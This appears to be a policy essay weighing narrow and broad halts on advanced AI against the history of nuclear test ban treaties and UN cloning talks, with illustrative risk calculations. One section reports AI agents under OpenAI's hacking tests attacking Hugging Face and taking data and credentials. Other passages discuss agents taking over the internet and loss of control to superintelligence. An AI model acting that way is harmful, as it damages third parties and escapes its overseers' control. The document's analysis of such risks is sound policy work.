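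Later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a separate dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general rather than superintelligence in the narrow sense, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred simply to a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

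Guo called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. That role conflicts with Trump's hostility to global regulation. Washington might prefer a treaty that let the two countries run the inspections themselves, but China would then have to explain why it had bypassed the UN.

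The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described a practical agenda that includes sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He has also suggested protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments can benefit from these measures without giving up any models. The measures resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, except that neither country has promised to give notice of large training runs.

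When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" but did not detail their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

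The most specific result was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Even if both kept to it, they could keep developing more capable models.

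Chip controls remain a serious obstacle to any broader agreement. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates on safety. But a compute cap would require China to tell the US where its chips are while the US is trying to limit how many China has. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

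### The European Union

The EU regulates the largest models but does not ban them. Under the AI Act, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The Sanders–Casar bill would use the same threshold to define which development must stop.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles the blocking power in Amodei's proposal, but it applies only to the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it elsewhere, including to develop the next one.

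| Actor | What the actor supports | Position on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, Casar and Ansari | Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | In favour |
| Sobel | Ban on superintelligence, with limits on precursors | In favour |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and waiting periods in law | Opposes stopping or pausing |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds shared by companies | Wants pacing without stopping |
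| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Pause if every company and country joins | Conditionally in favour |
| Trump administration | Voluntary audits and moderate joint rules with China | Opposed |
| Chinese government | Human control of AI and a central role for the UN | Has called for safety coordination, not a halt |
| European Union | Safety duties for large models | Regulates without a general halt |

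### Who would have to agree, and who would lose

A ban on superintelligence needs the consent of fewer governments than a low compute cap, at least at first. Trump told reporters in November that no country was close to the United States and China in AI. If he is right, an agreement between those two could cover most of the immediate danger. A low compute cap would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that supply chips or chip-making machines, as well as any country with a large undeclared cluster. Each could refuse or demand compensation.

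A domestic construction ban needs no foreign consent, but it would directly contradict Trump's policy. In November, he told communities to demand payment from data centre companies but not to shut them out. He also promised to penalise companies that built data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Such penalties would reduce the risk of a domestic halt driving construction overseas, but Trump promised them to get more data centres built in America.

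Breadth also changes which country gains from an agreement. A freeze at today's level would preserve whatever lead American companies have. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached the limit, and might close much of the gap by then. If each government cared only about its relative position, the United States should prefer the broader halt and China the narrower one.

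Bessent gives a reason for the United States to reject the broader halt anyway. He says any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He is wrong about where attacks come from, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. But his argument about defence still has some force, because during a freeze criminals could keep using existing models while defenders could not build better ones. A ban on superintelligence would let defenders keep improving their models.

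### Whether a narrow ban splits its opponents

A narrow ban would probably divide the AI industry. Companies that sell specialised software, rent out computing power or use today's models would lose little. Those trying to build superintelligence would lose their most ambitious project and have fewer allies in fighting the ban.

The evidence for such a split is strongest among public figures. Both Rice and Bannon backed the 2025 statement, as did former security officials and AI researchers. The evidence is weaker among people with power over legislation. Ansari, Sanders and Casar support a broad pause as well as the ban. Steinhauser and Khanna, who might have welcomed a narrower measure, emphasised a verifiable deal with China instead.

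The Sanders–Casar bill, however, is a poor test of whether a narrow proposal can divide the industry, because its pause on advanced AI gives more companies a reason to oppose it. ControlAI's narrower American draft would be a better test. If a chipmaker or cloud company endorsed that draft but still opposed the pause, that would be good evidence that a narrow proposal can divide the industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also become easier to hold to their own statements. A company that says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it has accepted the principle behind a ban. Its remaining objections concern who decides when the system is safe and what rivals do in the meantime. Legislators could ask such a company to support a law banning superintelligence until an independent body judges it controllable.

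### Whether rivals could trust a narrow ban

A ban on superintelligence alone has a short breakout time, because both countries could keep training better models until they were one step from building it. A government that took that step in secret might gain a lasting military advantage.

Breakout time affects trust because a longer secret project is more likely to be discovered. Suppose that inspectors are equally likely to discover a project in any month, and take three months on average. The chance that a project lasting T months escapes discovery is then e^(−T/3), or about 72 per cent for one month and 2 per cent for a year. The three-month average is only an illustration. If a secret project would take one month under a narrow ban and a year under a broad halt, the same inspections would be far more reassuring under the broad halt.

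This advantage depends on the broader rule being enforceable too, because countries that secretly improved their models under a frontier halt would soon use up the extra time.

The United States and China would have little reason to cheat if both accepted Miotti's argument that nobody could control superintelligence. Trump sounded both convinced and unconvinced at his press conference on 20 November, when he warned that AI "may be too super" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official could not safely assume from this that the United States would stop short of building superintelligence.

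Xi's call for human control does not settle the matter for American officials either. Casar wants human control to mean a ban on systems that people cannot control, but a government could use the same words to justify building a superintelligence that it expected to command. Trump and Xi could probably announce a ban on superintelligence as easily as they reached their understanding on military AI, because neither would have to stop anything immediately. To rely on the ban, each would need to know how close the other was to the limit, and they have not yet agreed on inspections that could show this.

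## What nuclear test bans and human cloning bans show about scope

Governments concluded three treaties on nuclear testing between 1963 and 1996, and the record seems to favour narrow bans. The 1963 treaty, which left underground tests lawful, took effect within ten weeks of its signing. The 1996 treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, is still not in force after 30 years. But a narrow ban on human cloning failed at the United Nations, despite very wide support, because many governments insisted on a broader one.

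### The partial ban of 1963

By the late 1950s, people in many countries wanted a test ban because of radioactive fallout from open-air tests. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) explains that the main obstacle was inspection. Experts concluded in 1958 that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could verify a ban on all tests. American military leaders still expected the Soviet Union to cheat, and Soviet leaders expected the inspectors to spy.

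The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. All three kept their weapons and laboratories during this informal moratorium, which lasted nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed the same month. In 1962 the nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests. Critics of an AI pause fear a similar surge when the pause ends.

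In September 1961, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev insisted on a comprehensive ban. He later offered to allow two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew that offer and accepted a partial ban. Negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

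Leaving out underground tests also won over the American armed forces. In return for their support, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty drove testing underground without impeding American or Soviet weapons development. According to the United Nations, 75 per cent of all Cold War test explosions took place underground. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Even so, fallout fell sharply, which was the treaty's main purpose.

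### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, the deputy American negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union wanted a comprehensive ban, but the Americans doubted they could verify one and worried about the reliability of their stockpile. He recalls that American diplomats wanted a lower limit and defence officials wanted a higher one. His Soviet counterpart, Timerbaev (2007), writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974* that he expected a figure between 100 and 300 kilotons. Both delegations left the choice to their leaders, who settled on 150 at a summit.

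The limit did constrain both countries. From 1972 to 1976, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above it, and the United States carried out about a dozen. However, the United States no longer seemed to need the very largest tests, and even the smaller tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

Verifying the limit was harder than detecting an explosion, because inspectors had to estimate the explosion's size from distant seismic readings. In a common formula, seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.85, or 10^(0.2/0.75), so a lawful test of 100 kilotons could look like an unlawful one of 185. American seismologists overestimated Soviet yields for years because they did not allow enough for the hard rock at the Soviet test site, which transmitted shocks differently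 from the softer rock in Nevada. Estimates of training compute based on models' test scores have a similar margin of error.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem, so they agreed to exchange geological data and to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, which stalled as American newspapers published leaked accusations of Soviet cheating. Without the data, scientists could neither confirm nor refute the accusations. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, and did so for 14 years without the verification system that everyone considered essential.

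New talks began in 1987 and produced much stricter verification rules in June 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the yield with a cable in a hole drilled near the explosion. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after its signing. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing, but American inspectors never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty.

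The negotiators were more successful with explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Because inspectors could not determine a government's intentions, the two countries agreed to classify explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty. That treaty allowed several charges to go off together with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but limited each charge to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on AI similarly avoids questions of intent by relying on its compute limits.

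### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Because it has no threshold and no exception for peaceful uses, inspectors only have to establish that a nuclear explosion took place. In this respect the broadest of the three bans is easier to verify than the 150-kiloton limit, although very small explosions can still escape notice. The treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons, and laboratories can still work on them without setting off explosions.

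The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear power or research reactors have ratified it. Nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 178 ratifications, according to a declaration from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Tonga added another in July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

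The 1963 treaty, by contrast, needed only three ratifications, so breadth is not the only reason the comprehensive ban has taken so long. If the ban had required any 100 ratifications instead of 44 particular ones, it would be in force today, though it would not bind the United States, China or Russia.

Testing has almost ceased anyway. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* records tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The Soviet Union and the United States had stopped before the treaty existed, after Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium in 1991 and Congress legislated one the following year. Countries can abandon this restraint more easily than a binding treaty. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that if one country resumed testing, others might do the same.

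| Treaty | What it left lawful | How others could check | Time from signing to entry into force | Testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial ban, 1963 | Underground tests | Detection from abroad | 66 days | Moved underground |
| Threshold ban, 1974 | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons | Seismic estimates, then measurement on site | 16 years | Continued below the limit until the early 1990s |
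| Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Weapons work without explosions | Monitoring stations | Not in force after 30 years | Nearly ceased |

### Did the narrow bans lead to the broad one?

The parties to the 1963 treaty named a permanent ban on all test explosions as their goal but set no deadline (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*). They took another 33 years to agree on a full ban. Kimball and Boese think the partial ban contributed to the delay because it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, which eased public pressure to go further.

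Governments also used the narrower treaties to put off a wider one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union resumed talks on a comprehensive ban in 1977. In 1982 the United States announced it would not return to those talks and would pursue the threshold treaty instead, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 1988 it opposed a proposal to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* notes.

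Kennedy could not have got a comprehensive ban in July 1963, because Khrushchev had ruled out even one inspection. If Kennedy had held out for one, he would probably have got no treaty, and open-air testing would have continued. The threshold treaty also gave American and Soviet scientists experience of measuring each other's tests. President Reagan had promised further talks on limiting and ultimately ending testing once that treaty's verification problems were solved.

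Ifft writes that the threshold treaty never had much support in the United States. Advocates of testing feared it would lead to a full ban, while many arms control supporters feared it would delay one. He thinks both were partly right. The partial ban probably weakened the campaign for a full one, but the dispute over inspections and the desire to keep testing were bigger obstacles. The end of the Cold War did more to stop testing than either narrower treaty.

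### Human cloning at the United Nations

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. Very few governments defended the practice. The dispute was over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and do not implant it in a womb. Both types of cloning start when a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell.

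The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. They objected to creating human embryos in order to destroy them, and feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of research cloning. They also argued that if laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, inspectors would struggle to stop someone from implanting one. Britain and other countries that permitted research cloning refused to give it up.

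Neither side could get a treaty on its own terms. In February 2005 the General Assembly's legal committee recommended a declaration instead, by 71 votes to 35 with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The full assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). The 84 states in favour were 54 per cent of those that voted or abstained, and fewer than half of the UN's 191 members.

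The UN declaration on human cloning asks governments to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government opposed to research cloning could read this as saying that every form is incompatible, while a government in favour could read it as banning only the forms that are. The declaration is not binding. *UN committee approves declaration on human cloning* (Mayor, 2005) reports that the vote ended three years of failure to reach a more binding agreement. Opponents said that so many countries voted against or abstained that the text lacked political weight (*UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, Times Higher Education, 2005).

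The failure did little practical harm, because many countries banned reproductive cloning themselves and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. But it shows that support for a narrow ban does not guarantee its adoption. People who want a broader ban may agree with everything in the narrow one and still vote against it if they think it would legitimise what it leaves out or use up their best chance of banning that too.

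The same could happen to a ban on superintelligence alone. Campaigners worried about jobs or data centres might refuse to back a bill that appeared to approve all other AI. But there is more room for compromise than there was over cloning, because people worried about AI risk can accept a higher compute threshold in return for better inspections, while people who believe it is wrong to destroy an embryo can't easily agree to the destruction of a limited number.

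### Easy compliance and shallow treaties

Countries have mostly complied with the treaties they sign, and some scholars have concluded that strong enforcement is seldom necessary. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn that compliance may be high only because governments choose undemanding treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that switches to easier music after its rehearsals are cut, and so makes few mistakes.

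"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Countries usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so heavier punishment is needed to prevent it. In the paper's model of a trade agreement, a 5 per cent cut in tariffs lasts if cheating leads to two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

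The Washington Naval Treaty required deeper changes than most treaties because it made governments scrap warships they already had. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

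By this definition, the depth of the 1963 test ban depends on which aim it is judged against. The treaty made three governments give up open-air testing, which was a large change if the aim was to reduce fallout. But it required little change in their weapons programmes, so their compliance is little evidence of whether they would have obeyed a treaty that required major changes to those programmes.

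A ban on superintelligence alone would require little of governments at first and might suddenly require a lot. While nobody could build superintelligence, every country would comply without doing anything differently. After several years of perfect compliance, large inspection budgets might look wasteful. Then a developer would come close to building superintelligence, and for the first time a government would have to give up something it badly wanted. A low compute cap would test compliance on the first day, when the possible gains from cheating were smaller.

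### Who joins and how much they give up

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, points out that a country has to comply with a treaty only while it is a member. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he argues that negotiators should therefore ask what would persuade countries to join and stay. A punishment large and credible enough to stop a country from leaving will also deter smaller violations. But punishments often hurt the countries that impose them, and a threat won't deter anyone if carrying it out would do those countries too much harm.

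Treaty designers can choose between what Barrett calls "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties, where "broad" refers to the number of countries that join, not the amount of activity a treaty forbids. A few committed countries might accept strict limits, while a treaty meant to include every country may need looser ones. Barrett favours wide membership and modest demands for problems such as climate change, where the total cost of action falls as more countries take part.

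Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether this trade-off is real, and Gilligan (2004) challenges it with a model in which it arises only if every member must accept the same limits. An AI treaty could avoid uniform limits by placing the heaviest duties on the United States and China and asking other countries mainly to register their chips. Since most frontier developers are in those two countries, a strict agreement between them could do more at first than a weak one with a hundred members.

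Barrett's main example of a successful threat is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with non-members. The threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, so members had their own reasons to carry it out. Members of an AI agreement would have a similar reason to withhold chips from non-members, since frontier development could otherwise move abroad. That would put heavy pressure on countries that import all their advanced chips, but less on China, which makes some of its own.

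### Where AI differs

The 1963 partial test ban was easy to verify because it covered only tests that other countries could detect from abroad. A ban on superintelligence alone would also be narrow, covering only the most dangerous systems, but training one gives off no shock wave or fallout for other countries to detect. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence ban would work.

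Among the AI proposals, a ban on building large data centres is the closest match to the 1963 treaty, because other countries could see violations from abroad. It would probably have the same weakness, since training could continue in existing buildings just as weapons development continued through underground tests.

A compute cap resembles the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Both allow an activity below a numerical limit, and both need on-site inspectors to measure it reliably. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did not need to change, because an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was in 1974. But a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models every year as training methods improve.

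The history of oil pollution gives some reason for optimism about rules on equipment. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where few people could see them, and ships discharged between three and 30 times the legal amount. Downs and colleagues describe how governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Compliance became almost perfect, partly because a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. The number of chips is likewise easier to check than what a model can do, but a country can hide chips more easily than a ship's owner can hide missing tanks.

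AI also has far more commercial and military value than human cloning. Governments failed to agree on a cloning treaty even though no army or large industry needed the technology. The companies and armed forces that would have to stop work on AI can lobby against a ban, and a country that cheated might gain much more than it would have from cloning. Governments could overcome these obstacles only if they believed the danger was correspondingly greater.

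Whether a narrow AI ban would lead to a wider one probably depends on which harms it removed. Fallout had driven the campaign against nuclear testing, and the partial ban eliminated most of the fallout. A ban on superintelligence alone would not lower anyone's electricity bill or protect anyone's job, so campaigns on those issues would probably continue. But it might satisfy people who mainly fear extinction, even if companies could still develop AI right up to the limit.

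A ban on releasing dangerous models to the public would be more likely to repeat the outcome of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It could prevent many of the incidents that alarm voters while companies kept developing more powerful models for internal use. Public pressure would then ease, much as it did when nuclear tests moved underground, but the danger of losing control of AI would not fall.

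## Weighing the chance of adoption against the risk removed

Even a halt that everyone obeyed would prevent only some of the harm people expect from AI. A ban on superintelligence would not stop a criminal from using an ordinary model to break into a hospital's computers, and a freeze on new models would leave existing ones in use. The value of campaigning for a halt depends on which dangers the halt would cover, how likely governments are to adopt it and how likely it is to hold.

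### Which dangers each halt would stop

Four dangers come up repeatedly in arguments for a halt: losing control of a superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and harm from models that people already use. The table shows the effect each halt would have if everyone obeyed it.

| Danger | Superintelligence-only ban | Compute cap | Capability pause | Frontier halt |
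|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to superintelligence | Prevents it | Prevents it while models below the cap stay safe | Prevents it if the tests work | Prevents it |
| Recursive self-improvement | Allows it until the last step | Slows it, but existing models can still do research | Stops it if AI research is a listed ability | Stops stronger models, but existing ones can still do research |
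| Cyber or biological attack | Little effect | Blocks most stronger models | Blocks new models with the listed abilities | Blocks stronger models |
| Harm from existing models | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless it covers models already on sale | No effect, unless governments remove the chips |

Under a ban on superintelligence alone, a company could automate nearly all of its AI research and stop only when the next model would be superintelligent. Barnett thinks governments should act earlier, because a model that speeds up research may produce a catastrophically dangerous successor. He also expects companies to have especially strong incentives to build such models, because their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can directly cause a disaster. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to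 build its next generation. Faster progress of this kind would leave less warning under a superintelligence-only ban.

A capability pause best addresses misuse, because regulators could name the abilities they feared most. None of the four halts would normally withdraw a model already on sale.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents caused a kind of harm that a ban on superintelligence would not cover. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises.

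The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirmed that the agents had obtained limited private data, and it called the attack a "warning shot".

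The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. A ban on releasing dangerous models would therefore not have prevented the attack, nor would a ban on superintelligence unless it also covered precursors. A compute cap of 10²⁵ operations very probably would have, because a model of that scale almost certainly took more compute to train than GPT-4. A frontier halt would also have prevented it if the halt had begun before OpenAI trained the model that spring.

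A capability pause might have come too late. The attack happened during a test of the ability that the pause would limit, so the evidence for stopping the model appeared only when the harm did. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring stronger safeguards during tests and stopping work at a lower level of ability.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. These models might already exist by the time governments adopted a halt, and most halts would leave existing models in use. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who shares that worry should rate a superintelligence-only ban lower than someone who counts only the risk of extinction.

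### Multiplying the three chances

A simple way to compare the halts is to multiply three numbers:

expected share of risk removed = A × E × S

A is the chance that the necessary governments adopt the halt. E is the chance that it holds once adopted. S is the share of the total risk it removes while it holds. The figures in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Halt | A | E | S | A × E × S |
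|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence-only ban | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0150 |
| Compute cap | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0210 |
| Capability pause | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0144 |
| Frontier halt | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0126 |

The superintelligence-only ban is the most likely to be adopted but the least likely to hold, because inspectors would struggle to recognise a violation and a cheat could complete one quickly. The frontier halt is the most likely to hold but the least likely to be adopted. The compute cap ranks first on these figures, although it is only half as likely to pass as the superintelligence-only ban.

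All four results are small. The largest is for the cap, where a campaign would remove about 2 per cent of the risk on average. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20 per cent, that would lower it by 0.42 percentage points. This could still be worth a great deal of effort, given what is at stake, but most campaigns for a halt would fail.

A narrow halt beats a broad one only if its advantage in adoption is larger than its disadvantage in everything else. Once adopted, the frontier halt removes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the risk on average, and the superintelligence-only ban removes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The ban therefore has to be more than 4.2 times as likely to pass. Here it is five times as likely, so it removes slightly more risk on average once the chance of adoption is included. To beat the compute cap, the ban would have to be more than 2.8 times as likely to pass, but it is only twice as likely.

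Small changes to the inputs reorder the table. If better inspections raised the narrow ban's E from 0.3 to 0.5, its result would rise to 0.025, putting it first. If the frontier halt's chance of adoption rose from 2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, its result would match the narrow ban's original 0.015. Polls and historical comparisons are not precise enough to distinguish a 2 per cent chance from one of 2.4 per cent.

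The choice of S depends partly on values. Miotti is concerned with extinction, and someone who counted only that risk might give the narrow ban an S of 0.9, which would make its result 0.027, the highest of the four. Someone who also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons would choose a lower S, and the compute cap might come first again.

### Why the chances are not independent

The formula treats A and E as separate, but changing a halt's design usually affects both. Carlsmith expects governments to be reluctant to set up a regime that will predictably fail, so better enforcement could make adoption more likely. If raising the narrow ban's E to 0.5 also raised its A to 0.12, the result would double to 0.03. But the improvement might require inspectors in military data centres, which governments would resist. If their resistance cut A from 0.10 to 0.06, the result would be 0.015,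 the same as before the improvement.

A serious incident could raise A, though not necessarily by the same proportion for every halt. If it tripled A for each one, the ranking would stay the same. If it raised A only for the frontier halt, that halt would overtake the compute cap once its A passed 3.3 per cent. If an ordinary commercial model caused a disaster, people might well want more than a ban on superintelligence.

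So far the July attack seems to have helped the narrow ban at least as much. Miotti reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties called for ControlAI's bill that summer, three days after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction. The attack had already alarmed many people, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the resignation.

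In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects agreement between the United States and China to become more plausible if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see the danger in existing systems. He thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, but may find it harder to reach an immediate deal on recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the narrow ban is more likely to be adopted, but AI might already be improving itself by the time it passed.

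The chance of adoption could also fall. Barnett expects businesses, armed forces and ordinary people to become more dependent on AI, and companies to gain more political influence. This would probably lower the chance most for broad halts, since they threaten more of what people rely on.

### How long a halt lasts and what researchers do meanwhile

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades, because better algorithms would erode the limits. E should therefore fall as the planned length of a halt increases. A halt with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years and a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20. However, Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

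S depends on how researchers use those years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from the existence of a model of a given ability and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. At a state hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 11 per cent after a year, even if nobody built a new model.

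In Gan's model, companies would learn nothing about safety if they spent a pause using all their computing power to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its stopgap. The step hazard would be just as large when they resumed, so the halt would postpone most of the danger without reducing it.

Gan's main scenario uses the extra time for safety research. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A regulator sets a maximum monthly hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without further safety research, the final model would have 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if the company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9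 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months.

Under one plan that meets both limits, the company does the safety research first and then follows its original path of development. This delays every milestone by the length of the first stage. But the company's supply of chips keeps growing, so it can follow the same path with a smaller share of them and use the rest for more safety research. Gan calculates that this would leave an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe and that customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. The drop in risk from 75 to 8 per cent is equivalent to an S of about 0.89, which is close to the illustrative figure for a frontier halt, and the delay is at most a year.

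That result depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. Nobody has measured this, so the scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as those judgements imply, no plan can meet both limits. A regulator would then have to accept more danger or a longer delay, and a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

### The cost of delay

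A halt also delays any benefits AI would bring. In the first of his essays on pacing, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, where waiting for a better surgeon may be wise but the patient could die in the meantime.

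His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on how much the expected medical advances would extend life. If they raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

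When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, a low initial risk favours launching at once and a higher one favours waiting, usually for less than ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast or very slow, because the danger either falls quickly or hardly falls at all. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. This advice fits a late, narrow halt much better than a freeze at today's level.

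The calculation covers only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he rejects Bostrom's conclusion even though he is one of the people it is meant to benefit.

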